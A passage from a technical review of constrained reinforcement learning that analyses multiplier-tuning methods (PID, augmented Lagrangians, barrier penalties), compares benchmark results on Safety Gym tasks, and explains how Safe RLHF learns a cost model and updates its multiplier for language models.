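Researchers still disagree about whether the gains are easy to choose. Dai and colleagues found that PID control reduced oscillation in a running task, but complained that its three gains are sensitive and slow to tune. In their comparison, PID control kept average cost within the limit on all four Safety Gym tasks but earned less reward than an ordinary multiplier on each. When a car had to reach goals, for example, PID control earned 15.5 and the ordinary multiplier earned 28.1. Dai and colleagues were presenting a rival method, so they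 may have put less effort into tuning PID, but other users could easily have the same difficulty.

### Rescaling the gradients

The correct λ grows with the scale of the reward, so gains that suit one task can fail on another simply because its rewards are larger. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by measuring how strongly reward and cost each pull on the policy. They train the policy with

$$(1-u)\,\nabla J_R - u\,\beta\,\nabla J_C, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lVert\nabla J_R\rVert}{\lVert\nabla J_C\rVert}$$

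β makes the reward and cost gradients equally strong when λ = 1. In the two-action example with the reward multiplied by ten, the reward gradient is ten times the cost gradient, so β is 10 and the gradients still cancel at λ = 1.

They tested this on the point robot with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. The three training runs differed greatly without β, but their cost and reward curves were nearly identical with it. A version that compared changes in the policy's behavior instead of gradient sizes also worked, but less uniformly.

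With this correction, λ no longer measures how much reward a looser limit would add, because that quantity is now λβ and β changes during training. β also depends on noisy gradient estimates, so the implementation smooths it.

### Other controllers

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tried ordinary PID control in their algorithm and found that the oscillation remained. They point out that if the first policy is very unsafe and the limit is tight, the integral grows quickly. Their replacement turns the sum into a weighted average:

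$$I \leftarrow I + w\,(\Delta - I), \qquad 0 < w \le 1$$

The average can't grow beyond the largest excess seen so far, so it prevents the worst overshoot. But it gives up the main benefit of an integral. When cost settles at the limit, the average decays to zero and so does the penalty, so a task that needs a positive multiplier ends up slightly over the limit. The pseudocode in the paper avoids this by applying only upward corrections, but then the integral term can never fall. The tests covered two Safety Gym tasks and changed the critics and the exploration as well as the multiplier.

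*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses another engineering technique, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). The controller estimates the combined effect of everything that pushes cost away from its target, including the unknown effect of the policy's learning, and adjusts λ to cancel it. The ordinary update and PID control are special cases of its formula. The paper reports less oscillation in simulation and leaves real robots to future work.

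### Changing the policy's learning rate

Another remedy adjusts the policy's learning rate rather than λ. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* because they observed that the best learning rate depends on λ. In a task with a running car, a learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 when they held λ at 1, but the smaller rate worked better at λ = 5.

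Because the Lagrangian gets steeper as λ grows, their analysis leads to two rules that lower the policy's learning rate as λ rises:

$$\frac{H_1}{\lambda + H_2} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{H_1'}{(\lambda + H_2')^2}$$

With the settings used for the first rule, $H_1 = 0.001$ and $H_2 = 3$, the learning rate falls from 0.00033 at λ = 0 to 0.000125 at λ = 5. This resembles dividing the gradient by 1 + λ, except that Adam cancels changes in gradient scale but not in the learning rate.

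An adaptive rate prevents oversized policy steps when λ is large. It doesn't remove the delay in λ, and in the two-action example it would change the period of the swings without damping them. Chen and colleagues use a PID multiplier in all their main experiments, so their results show what an adaptive rate adds to PID control. Each rule replaces one learning rate with two constants. The theory behind the rules assumes that the Lagrangian is strongly convex, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is generally untrue in reinforcement learning.

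The experiments compared both adaptive rules with four constant learning rates on four robot tasks, with a cost limit of 10 and five runs each. The adaptive rules did better than every constant rate on the two circling tasks and about as well as the best one on the two running tasks. The same constants worked on all four tasks.

In a sensitivity test on the running car, the adaptive rules made reward more predictable but did not make it easier to meet the cost limit. The test scaled the learning rates up and down together, giving eight settings. Across these settings, average return had a standard deviation of about 15 with the adaptive rules, compared with 41 with a constant rate. Average cost stayed within the limit at five settings with the constant rate, four with the first adaptive rule and five with the second.

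### Adding a quadratic penalty

An *augmented Lagrangian* keeps the multiplier and adds a penalty on the square of the excess:

$$J_R - \lambda\,(J_C-d) - \frac{\beta}{2}\,(J_C-d)^2$$

Here β is a fixed penalty coefficient, not the earlier ratio of gradients. Differentiating the last two terms gives an effective multiplier of $\lambda + \beta(J_C - d)$ on the cost gradient. The penalty therefore damps oscillation in the two-action example exactly as a proportional gain of β would.

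PID control computes the multiplier once per batch from recorded costs. A quadratic penalty is part of the policy's objective, so the effective multiplier can change within a single update as the predicted cost changes. This reduces the delay, but an inaccurate cost critic can distort the correction. Stooke and colleagues also note that the quadratic penalty adds a second curvature term that can counteract the damping.

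Dai and colleagues use this idea in augmented proximal policy optimization (APPO), with σ as the penalty coefficient. The weight on cost in the policy update is max(0, λ + σ(J_C − d)), so it declines gradually as cost falls below the limit d and reaches zero when cost is λ/σ below it. With λ = 1 and σ = 0.1, for example, the penalty starts when cost is 10 below the limit. σ is also the multiplier's step size, and the algorithm raises it when violations are too large.

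In a running task with a four-legged ant, the cost limit was 103.12. An ordinary multiplier ended with an average cost of 80.9 and a return of 998, leaving part of the allowed cost unused. APPO ended with a cost of 102.2 and a return of 1,063, and PID control with 100.8 and 1,039. APPO's quadratic term thus recovered some of the reward lost when a multiplier overshoots, though PID control recovered much of it too.

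*PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the penalty only above the limit. Its default penalty coefficient equals the multiplier's step size, which makes the penalty weak. In the two-action example at η = 0.01, it would shrink each swing by only about 3%. The policy update printed in the paper also squares the estimated change in cost since the last policy, not the excess over the limit, so it acts more to discourage increases in cost than as the penalty described in the paper's theory.

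They add what they call momentum to the multiplier update:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d) + k_d\,(J_C - J_C^{\text{previous}})\bigr)$$

Although the last term looks like derivative control, it has the same effect as a proportional gain of $k_d$, apart from the resets at zero. This is because λ is a running sum, and the successive changes in cost add up to the total change since training began. Ding, Gao and colleagues don't compare their method with PID control, so their experiments can't show whether the quadratic penalty improves on a proportional term alone.

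They do show that the momentum term helps. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with separate limits on how often its joints exceeded thresholds for position, speed and torque. Over five random seeds, the torque violation rate averaged 0.0084% without momentum and 0.0042% with it, against a limit of 0.005%. Even with momentum, two of the five runs clearly broke a limit.

On the same robot, an ordinary PPO-Lagrangian also met all three limits, and its reward was only about 2% lower than with the momentum version. The *PPO-EAL* figures in that comparison come from the only one of five seeds on which the method without momentum met every limit. The gap was much larger on a robot arm, where the reward was 18.7 for PPO-Lagrangian and 33.7 for the version with momentum, but APPO reached 33.8.

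The method requires tuning a penalty coefficient and a momentum gain as well as the multiplier's step size. Raising the coefficient to 10 or 20 times its default did little harm, but the robot broke one of its limits at 50 and 100 times the default. Ding, Gao and colleagues suggest that a large penalty amplifies noise and may require retuning the momentum gain.

They also trained a real robot arm to fit a gear onto a shaft. It succeeded in 80% of 20 trials, compared with 30% for PPO without constraints, and its average peak contact force in successful trials fell from 53.4 to 28.7 newtons. Adding momentum reduced the force further, to 21.5 newtons. These results support constraining contact force, but the only outside baseline was unconstrained training.

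Damping becomes harder when each state has its own multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to output these multipliers. According to the paper, such a network makes oscillation worse, partly because it can carry high penalties over from hazards to safe places nearby. To counter this, the method adds a quadratic penalty and trains the network towards calculated target values.

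### Penalties that start before the limit

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, do away with the stored multiplier. Their method, also called PCPO but unrelated to the earlier projection method, uses a barrier that gets steeper as the policy approaches the limit. If g is the predicted cost minus the limit, the price of cost is

$$\begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\tau\,|g|} & \text{if } g \le -1/\tau^2 \\[2mm] \tau & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

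With the default τ = 20, the penalty weight is 0.05 when cost is 1 below the limit and 0.5 when cost is 0.1 below. The weight stops rising at 20, just before cost reaches the limit, and stays at 20 when the policy exceeds the limit. Because the weight is capped, the method can start from an infeasible policy, which IPO's plain logarithmic barrier does not allow.

A positive λ penalizes cost on both sides of the limit, which causes cautious overshoot. Yang, Wang and colleagues are therefore not quite right to justify their barrier by saying that the Lagrangian method imposes no penalty while the constraint holds. The barrier differs from the Lagrangian method in that its penalty weight depends on the current distance from the limit, not on past violations, so the weight can't build up and then take a long time to fall.

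This stability comes with some loss of reward. In the two-action example, the penalty per unit of cost reaches 1 when the cost is 0.05 below the limit, so the policy settles at p = 0.25 and earns 0.25 instead of 0.30. The loss equals 1/τ, which matches the corresponding part of the paper's theoretical bound. A larger τ reduces the loss but makes the barrier more abrupt.

The method also no longer guarantees that the penalty will eventually be large enough. Like a fixed penalty, the barrier is too weak if large rewards push the correct multiplier above its cap, which is 20 here.

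The experiments used four walking and running robots with speed limits and six random seeds. PCPO's average cost was within the limit on all four. For the half-cheetah, with a limit of 450, the results were:

| method | return | cost |
|---|---|---|
| PCPO | 3,747 ± 167 | 432 ± 16 |
| APPO | 3,373 ± 257 | 449 ± 4 |
| IPO | 3,835 ± 427 | 476 ± 29 |
| TRPO with an ordinary multiplier | 3,303 ± 1,634 | 515 ± 294 |

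The ordinary multiplier looks very unstable here, but it may not have been a strong baseline. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, it had a step size of 0.01 and a cap of 2. Under the plain update rule, a cost 200 over the limit would take λ from zero to the cap in a single iteration, and costs in these tasks run into the hundreds. The comparison also doesn't include a PID multiplier.

PCPO also adds a bonus for actions that strongly affect cost when the policy is near the limit. The bonus has several hyperparameters, and the preprint reports that its best weight varied between tasks and even between random seeds, so the researchers tuned it for each setting. The reported advantage may therefore come partly from extra tuning.

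The paper also states that PCPO's total violations are always lower than those of Lagrangian methods, by a margin that grows without limit. The proof compares lower bounds on how much each method improves its objective per update. A method with a higher lower bound can still violate the constraint more often, so the proof doesn't establish the claim.

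## Which methods keep to their cost limits in benchmarks?

On simulated robots, methods with an adjustable multiplier usually bring average cost close to the limit but often leave it somewhat above. Speed limits are easier to meet than limits on contact with obstacles. On obstacle tasks, CPO exceeds the limit more often than PPO-Lagrangian, although CPO has stronger theoretical guarantees. The rankings also change with the cost limit, the software library and how a study counts violations.

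### A Safety Gym task in detail

Most comparisons include PointGoal1, the Safety Gym task in which a small robot drives to a goal past circular hazards. "Point" is the robot, "Goal" is the task and 1 is the difficulty level. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the usual cost limit of 25 lets the robot spend 2.5% of its time in hazards. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a successor to Safety Gym, reports an average cost of 48 for ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, so the robot must roughly halve its time in hazards to meet the limit. It can't do this by memorizing a route, because the simulator rearranges the layout for every episode.

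The other robots are Car, which steers with two separately driven wheels, and the four-legged Doggo. In the Button task, the robot must press a highlighted button while avoiding the wrong buttons, hazards and moving objects called gremlins. In Push, it must move a box to a goal. Level 0 has no obstacles, and level 2 has many more than level 1. Three robots, three tasks and two levels with obstacles make 18 constrained tasks.

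### Lagrangian methods against CPO in 2019

Ray and colleagues ran five algorithms on all 18 tasks with a cost limit of 25 and three random seeds. PPO and TRPO were the unconstrained baselines, and PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO were the constrained methods. They trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and the Doggo robot for 100 million.

To average over such different tasks, they divided every result by the corresponding result for ordinary PPO. The violation score is the excess over the limit, as a fraction of PPO's excess, and is zero for any run within the limit. The cost rate is the average cost per step over the whole of training. The averages over the 18 tasks were:

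| algorithm | return | final violation | cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

On a task where PPO has a cost of 50, a violation score of 0.026 corresponds to a cost of 25.65, and CPO's score corresponds to about 40. Safe runs count as zero in this score and can't offset unsafe ones, so even a method whose cost fluctuates around the limit scores slightly above zero. The Lagrangian methods therefore came about as close to the limit as one could expect, but their returns were at least two thirds lower than PPO's.

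The results for Doggo were worse. PPO-Lagrangian's average return was 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.05. CPO averaged 0.55 but exceeded the cost limit by slightly more than ordinary PPO, which has no cost constraint. Ordinary PPO could train Doggo to walk, so the difficulty was learning to walk safely.

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to keep to its cost limits to approximation errors, and infer that their tasks are harder than those in its original tests. They note that their finding contradicts the 2017 result, in which CPO stayed close to its limits and a simple stored multiplier did not. Joshua Achiam is an author of both papers, so the conflicting result did not come from a rival group running CPO carelessly.

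Differences between the two tests could also have affected the results. Most of the 2017 experiments added a learned safety margin to the cost. Ray and colleagues left it out and limited the undiscounted cost of 1,000-step episodes, whereas CPO's prediction formula applies to discounted cost. TRPO-Lagrangian uses the same kind of trust-region step as CPO, so the large gap between their results probably comes mainly from how they set λ. CPO has no stored multiplier to correct persistent errors in its predictions.

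On the older tasks, Lagrangian methods still have the weaknesses that Achiam and colleagues described. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) tested PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on two of the Circle tasks from 2017 and found them too cautious with the point robot and slow to meet the limit with the ant. The paper proposes a method without a multiplier, which was a reason to look for these faults, but both were already known. The 2017 and 2019 results may each be right for their own tasks.

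### Do newer implementations agree?

Ji and colleagues expanded the suite to 40 navigation tasks, meaning tasks with obstacles or boundaries, and added velocity tasks, in which a robot earns reward for running but incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. They tested the algorithms in their SafePO library. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page of results from a related library, covers eight of the navigation tasks and the same six velocity tasks. Counting the tasks on which average cost was at most 25 gives:

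| algorithm | SafePO, 20 level-1 navigation tasks | SafePO, 6 velocity tasks | OmniSafe, 8 navigation tasks | OmniSafe, 6 velocity tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 9 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| CPO | 8 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Half of OmniSafe's navigation tasks are at level 2, which partly explains its lower counts. On the same eight tasks, SafePO gives the same totals as OmniSafe, three for PPO-Lagrangian and zero for CPO. This gives some support to the 2019 ranking, although the two libraries share developers.

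PPO-Lagrangian kept to the cost limit on 14 tasks, but on seven of them it earned less than 15% of ordinary PPO's return, and on one its return was negative. A robot that hardly moves can meet most cost limits, so compliance means little unless the return is also reported.

On the velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% lower cost than PPO and 45% lower reward. Four of the 48 results in Ji and colleagues' table exceed the cost limit, although they write that all the constrained algorithms met it on these tasks. The largest exception is TRPO-Lagrangian's cost of 59.85 with the humanoid robot. OmniSafe reports almost the same average for that case, 59.56, with a standard deviation of 117, so a few evaluations with very high costs could explain the high average.

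Some of CPO's poor results in 2019 may have been due to OpenAI's code. Ji and colleagues ran both that code and SafePO's on four navigation tasks. With OpenAI's code, PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on all four, while CPO's costs were 2.0 to 3.7 times the limit. With SafePO's code, CPO's costs were 1.1 to 1.75 times the limit, and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on two tasks. On one of those, PointGoal1, CPO came closer to the limit than PPO-Lagrangian, at 1.1 times the limit compared with 1.5.

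Two of the 16 constrained algorithms in OmniSafe's results stayed within the cost limit on all 14 tasks. Both end an episode as soon as its cost reaches the limit. PPO with this rule also earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on all eight navigation tasks. But on five of them its average cost was exactly the limit of 25.00, with a standard deviation of zero, so apparently the cutoff ended every evaluated episode and the policy had not learned to stay within the limit by itself. Keeping the same guarantee after deployment would require a robot that someone can safely stop at any moment.

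### The reward-cost frontier

Spoor and colleagues studied PPO with a multiplier more closely on eight tasks. Four were Circle, Goal, Button and Push with the Point robot, and four were speed-limited running with the Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant robots. On each task, they first tried 25 fixed multipliers, then compared three ways of setting the multiplier at each of two cost limits. They used ten seeds for each setting, for a total of 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

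Each of the 25 fixed multipliers produces policies whose average return and average cost can be plotted as a point. The upper edge of these points, the *reward-cost frontier*, shows the highest return achieved in training at each level of cost. The steeper this edge is, the more a stricter cost limit reduces return.

In the Circle task, the frontier is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it, so a limit of 150 is hardly a constraint. In the Button task, the frontier is nearly straight. In Hopper, it is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

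If the theory of constrained problems applies, the dent in Hopper's curve can't be part of the true frontier, because mixing cautious and fast policies would give higher reward at the same cost. Probably either training failed to find the best policies in the middle range, or smoothing and averaging over seeds distorted the curve.

Spoor and colleagues used these curves to choose a fixed multiplier for each limit. For PointGoal1, they chose 2.31 at a limit of 25 and 4.67 at a limit of 10. They compared these fixed multipliers with the ordinary gradient update and with a PID controller, which also responds to the current excess. The table gives average cost over the last 5% of training, with return in parentheses. The last column shows which method had the highest return among those within the limit.

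| task | limit | fixed λ | gradient update | PID | best within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 3.9 (43.4) | 9.6 (42.4) | 4.1 (41.3) | fixed |
| Circle | 25 | 4.8 (45.2) | 19.9 (41.8) | 23.4 (46.1) | PID |
| Goal | 10 | 8.5 (5.8) | 9.1 (6.6) | 27.5 (22.3) | gradient |
| Goal | 25 | 25.5 (23.8) | 25.5 (22.8) | 30.8 (24.7) | none |
| Button | 10 | 11.4 (0.3) | 7.8 (0.5) | 15.6 (3.8) | gradient |
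| Button | 25 | 14.1 (3.8) | 26.7 (5.6) | 24.9 (5.4) | PID |
| Push | 10 | 11.9 (0.9) | 8.9 (0.6) | 10.7 (2.0) | gradient |
| Push | 25 | 28.1 (5.0) | 25.4 (4.4) | 20.4 (5.5) | PID |
| Hopper | 25 | 6.3 (1,292) | 24.5 (1,683) | 26.6 (1,444) | gradient |
| Hopper | 400 | 429 (1,980) | 358 (1,683) | 347 (1,713) | PID |
| Walker2d | 25 | 3.0 (2,669) | 22.6 (3,128) | 29.8 (3,132) | gradient |
| Walker2d | 400 | 410 (4,334) | 382 (3,400) | 418 (4,089) | gradient |
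| HalfCheetah | 25 | 4.8 (2,862) | 22.3 (2,746) | 16.8 (2,965) | PID |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 284 (4,089) | 315 (2,940) | 387 (3,366) | fixed |
| Ant | 25 | 0.5 (−2,602) | 27.8 (3,387) | 18.6 (3,332) | PID |
| Ant | 400 | 506 (4,023) | 323 (2,727) | 377 (2,204) | gradient |

The gradient update met the limit in 12 of the 16 cases, and the other two methods did so in nine each. It never exceeded the limit by more than 2.8. No method was best throughout, and on six of the eight tasks the best method changed with the limit. In the Button results, for example, the gradient update was the only method to meet the limit of 10 but also the only one to exceed the limit of 25.

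The fixed multiplier did worse than one might expect, given that it was chosen after 250 training runs. With a cost limit of 25, agents trained with it incurred at most a quarter of the allowed cost on each of the four velocity tasks. With a limit of 400, they exceeded the limit on three of the four. Spoor and colleagues attribute a large miss on one task to smoothing the curve they used to choose the multiplier.

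The PID results are weak evidence about PID control in general, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting, with proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and no derivative term. On PointGoal1, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 only reduced the controller's cost from 30.8 to 27.5. With an excess of about 17, a gain of 0.0001 raises λ by only 0.0017 per iteration, or about 3 over the 1,750 iterations of training. λ would therefore rise from 1 to about 4, which is below the 4.67 that Spoor and colleagues chose as the fixed value. Training may have ended before λ was large enough to enforce the limit. The gradient update, with a step size of 0.035, could change λ at least 20 times as fast at that excess.

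Ji and colleagues used a proportional gain of 0.1 and an integral gain of 0.01, which are 1,000 and 100 times larger than those in the other study. The two controllers share a name but behave very differently, so the studies' PID results aren't directly comparable.

Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every method at several cost limits, some on steep parts of the frontier and some on flat parts. For PointGoal1, they suggest limits of 15 and 40. They tested only PPO in depth. A preliminary run of the Circle task with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old data, produced a different frontier and a worse trade-off.

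### When does a method comply?

At a limit of 25 on PointGoal1, the average costs were 25.48 for the fixed multiplier, 25.52 for the gradient update and 30.84 for PID, so all three exceeded the limit. The first two exceeded it by only about half an unsafe step per 1,000, while PID exceeded it by about six. A table that only marks violations doesn't show this large difference.

On Hopper at the same limit, the table records a pass for the gradient update, with an average cost of 24.54, and a fail for PID, with 26.56. Their standard deviations were 6.23 and 15.69. If these describe the spread between runs, and costs are roughly normally distributed, about 53% of the gradient runs met the limit, compared with 46% of the PID runs. With ten runs each, the difference of 2 between the averages has a standard error of more than 5, so the data don't show that either method is more likely to comply.

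The share of compliant runs can also differ when the averages agree. For PointGoal1, the same calculation gives a share of about 40% for the fixed multiplier and 18% for the gradient update. The gradient update was more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.56 against 1.82, so more of its runs ended just above the limit. For someone deploying a single policy, the average over runs matters less than the chance that this policy complies and the size of any violation.

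Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter cost limit than the one they need. With the gradient update on Hopper, about 95% of runs would meet a limit of 25 if the average cost were 15 and the spread stayed the same. On PointGoal1, an average of 24 would be enough. The right margin therefore depends on how much the cost varies between runs, which a designer can't learn from one or two runs.

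Small evaluations also add noise. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost on PointGoal1 was 37.6 in SafePO's results and 25.8 in OmniSafe's. Both libraries report averages over ten evaluations, and OmniSafe gives a standard deviation of 35. If that is the spread between evaluations, OmniSafe's average has a standard error of about 11, so the gap between the libraries could be chance. With a PID multiplier, OmniSafe's average cost was almost the same (25.7), but the standard deviation was only 7.8 and the return was 8.4 instead of 13.0.

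Ray and colleagues propose ranking any agent that meets the constraint above any agent that doesn't. This rule makes sense when the limit marks a real boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, but it can give odd results when applied to averages. On Ant with a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier met the limit with a return of −2,602, so the rule ranks it above the gradient update, which had a return of 3,387 and a cost of 27.8.

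### Cost during training

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many benchmarks compare only the return and cost of the final policy. That policy can meet its cost limit even after thousands of violations during training. Those violations are harmless in a simulator, but not when a robot learns in a real building.

Ray and colleagues report the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over the whole of training. They count all costs, not only those above the limit, because equal totals usually mean equal amounts of harm. If the cost rate times the episode length is at most 25, the average cost per training episode met the limit of 25. They acknowledge two weaknesses. In a long run, low costs later in training can hide a dangerous start, and a run whose episode costs swing between 0 and 50 gets the same score as one that stays at 25.

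To measure how much costs swung during training, Ji and colleagues sorted them into bands from "strongly safe" to "strongly unsafe". PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training in both extremes than CPO, whose costs stayed closer to the limit. A PID multiplier reduced the time in the most unsafe band while earning similar rewards. PID was therefore steadier during training, although it met the final limit on fewer navigation tasks than PPO-Lagrangian in the same study. Ji and colleagues also warn that too large a step size for the multiplier causes oscillation, while too small a step size slows learning.

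OmniSafe's *Case Study* reaches a similar conclusion from four tasks with five seeds each. PPO-Lagrangian had larger extremes of cost, which PID control markedly reduced. But the plots leave out points more than three standard deviations from the average, which could include the worst violations. The study also describes P3O as more conservative and safer than PPO-Lagrangian. In OmniSafe's table of final results, however, P3O exceeded the limit on all eight navigation tasks, with average costs from 28.5 to 85.9, so that description doesn't extend beyond the tasks in the plots.

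More recent training curves in *SteinGate* (2026), which proposes a competing method, show PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian exceeding the limit for long periods. CPO's cost stayed close to the limit or above it. Ray and colleagues doubt that better tuning can remove such violations entirely. Algorithms like PPO discard their data after every update, so they must keep encountering unsafe events to learn to avoid them. To get around this, Ray and colleagues suggest methods that store past experience or learn a model of the environment.

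## How does Safe RLHF apply the method to language models?

Safe RLHF trains a language model to give helpful answers while keeping their average harmfulness under a limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. Safe RLHF adds a cost and a multiplier. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as the first to combine RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning. The cost function also has to be learned from people, because no simple program can measure the harm in a paragraph of text the way a simulator can count the steps a robot spends in a hazard.

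### Separate labels for help and harm

In ordinary RLHF, annotators choose which of two answers is better overall, so they have to weigh helpfulness against safety. If someone asks how to pick a lock, for example, a detailed answer is more helpful, but a refusal may be safer. Dai and colleagues had annotators judge the two qualities separately. Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and financial crime. They then ranked pairs of answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

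Annotators agreed with each other about 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers also trained a model on these overall preferences with ordinary RLHF. It became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than that of the model trained with Safe RLHF.

### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The reward model reads a question and an answer and outputs a score R. Training minimizes

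$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_w)-R(y_l)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that annotators found more helpful and $y_l$ is the other one. This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so the scores have no natural zero. That does no harm in a reward, but a cost limit needs a fixed zero to refer to.

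The cost model therefore learns from the safety labels as well as the comparisons:

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\bigr)\;-\;\log\sigma\bigl(s_w C(y_w)\bigr)\;-\;\log\sigma\bigl(s_l C(y_l)\bigr)$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful answer, and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term pushes the cost of the more harmful answer above that of the other. The second and third terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

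Suppose an unsafe answer has a cost of 2 and a safe one has a cost of −1. The three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. If we add 3 to both costs, the first term stays at 0.05, but the safe answer's cost becomes 2 and its label term rises to 2.13. The labels therefore set the zero point of the cost scale, which the comparisons don't determine. Each label works like a comparison with an imaginary answer exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

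In the first round of training, the sign of the cost matched the annotators' label on 95.6% of test answers. In the two later rounds it matched on 84.5% and 85.9%, perhaps because the researchers had added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The cost model correctly identified the more harmful of two answers about three times out of four.

Dai and colleagues also tried the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, and the policy's harmlessness improved much less. The comparisons probably help because they rank answers within each class. If every answer to a prompt is unsafe, the policy can still learn which ones are less bad.

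Safe RLHF limits the average cost of answers because training can't guarantee the ideal, which is a cost of zero or less for every answer. Unlike a count of unsafe steps, this cost can be negative, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average zero. Safe RLHF lowered the limit to −3 in later rounds, but nine answers at −5 and one at 15 would still meet it. The limit therefore controls the share of harmful answers only indirectly.

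### From two scores to a policy update

In the reinforcement learning stage, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete answer. The reward model and the cost model score only the finished answer, so reward and cost are zero at every token before the last.

RLHF also penalizes the policy for drifting away from a *reference model*, usually the model from which training started. Without this KL penalty, the policy could find odd text that the reward model scores too highly. Let $k_t$ be the logarithm of the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Safe RLHF gives half of the penalty to each signal:

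$$\hat r_t = r_t - \frac{\beta}{2}k_t, \qquad \hat c_t = c_t + \frac{\beta}{2}k_t$$

The split makes sense once the two signals are combined and divided by 1 + λ, as in PPO-Lagrangian:

$$\frac{\hat r_t-\lambda\hat c_t}{1+\lambda} = \frac{r_t-\lambda c_t}{1+\lambda}-\frac{\beta}{2}k_t$$

The weight of the KL penalty is β/2 for any value of the multiplier λ. If the whole penalty were applied to the reward, its weight would be β/(1 + λ). A rise in λ from 1 to 9 would then cut the weight to a fifth of its earlier value, just when large changes to the policy are most likely.

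The KL penalty also gives every multiplier a single best policy, as the entropy term did in the two-action example, but its smoothing is weak. With β = 0.1, the setting in all three rounds, and λ = 1, training to the optimum would multiply the ratio of two answers' probabilities by about 22,000 in favor of the answer whose R − C is one unit higher.

The algorithm uses GAE to estimate separate advantages for $\hat r$ and $\hat c$. Because the scores come late, the advantages of early tokens depend almost entirely on value predictions. The cost critic therefore has to predict from a half-written answer whether the full answer will be harmful.

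The paper's formula clips the reward and cost terms separately, and the cost clip appears to be on the wrong side. It takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, as PPO does, but PPO maximizes its objective, whereas the cost term should be minimized. As a result, the clip doesn't stop an update from pushing a costly token's probability below the permitted range, and if the probability rises above the range, the cost term provides no gradient to bring it back down. SafePO and OmniSafe avoid this by merging the reward and cost advantages before clipping.

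### The logarithmic multiplier update

Safe RLHF adjusts the logarithm of the multiplier:

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,(J_C-d)$$

Here α is a step size, d is the cost limit and $J_C$ is a moving average of the cost model's outputs. (The paper includes the limit in $J_C$.) The extra factor of λ comes from differentiating $\lambda(J_C-d)$ with respect to ln λ. Because the update changes ln λ rather than λ directly, λ stays positive without a reset at zero.

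Suppose α = 0.04, the limit is −3 and the average cost is −1, so the excess is 2. A plain update would add 0.08 to λ wherever it started. The logarithmic update multiplies λ by $e^{0.08\lambda}$:

| λ before | λ after | change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1008 | +0.0008 |
| 0.5 | 0.520 | +0.020 |
| 1 | 1.083 | +0.083 |
| 5 | 7.46 | +2.46 |

For small steps, λ changes by roughly $\alpha\lambda^2$ times the excess, so it changes very slowly when it is small. With a constant excess of 2, λ takes 114 updates to climb from 0.1 to 1, compared with 12 under the plain rule. If a long safe period shrinks λ, the policy could face almost no penalty when harmful answers return.

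A large multiplier, by contrast, can grow too fast. Starting from 1 with the same constant excess, λ reaches 8.4 after 12 updates, 62 after 14 and about 8,500 after 15. The cost would normally fall before then, and dividing by 1 + λ keeps the policy update from exploding too. But with λ that large, the policy would learn almost entirely from cost, so an upper bound on λ seems prudent. Using the logarithm doesn't remove the delay that causes oscillation, because ln λ is still a running sum of past violations, and the moving average adds some more delay.

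### Three rounds of training in 2023

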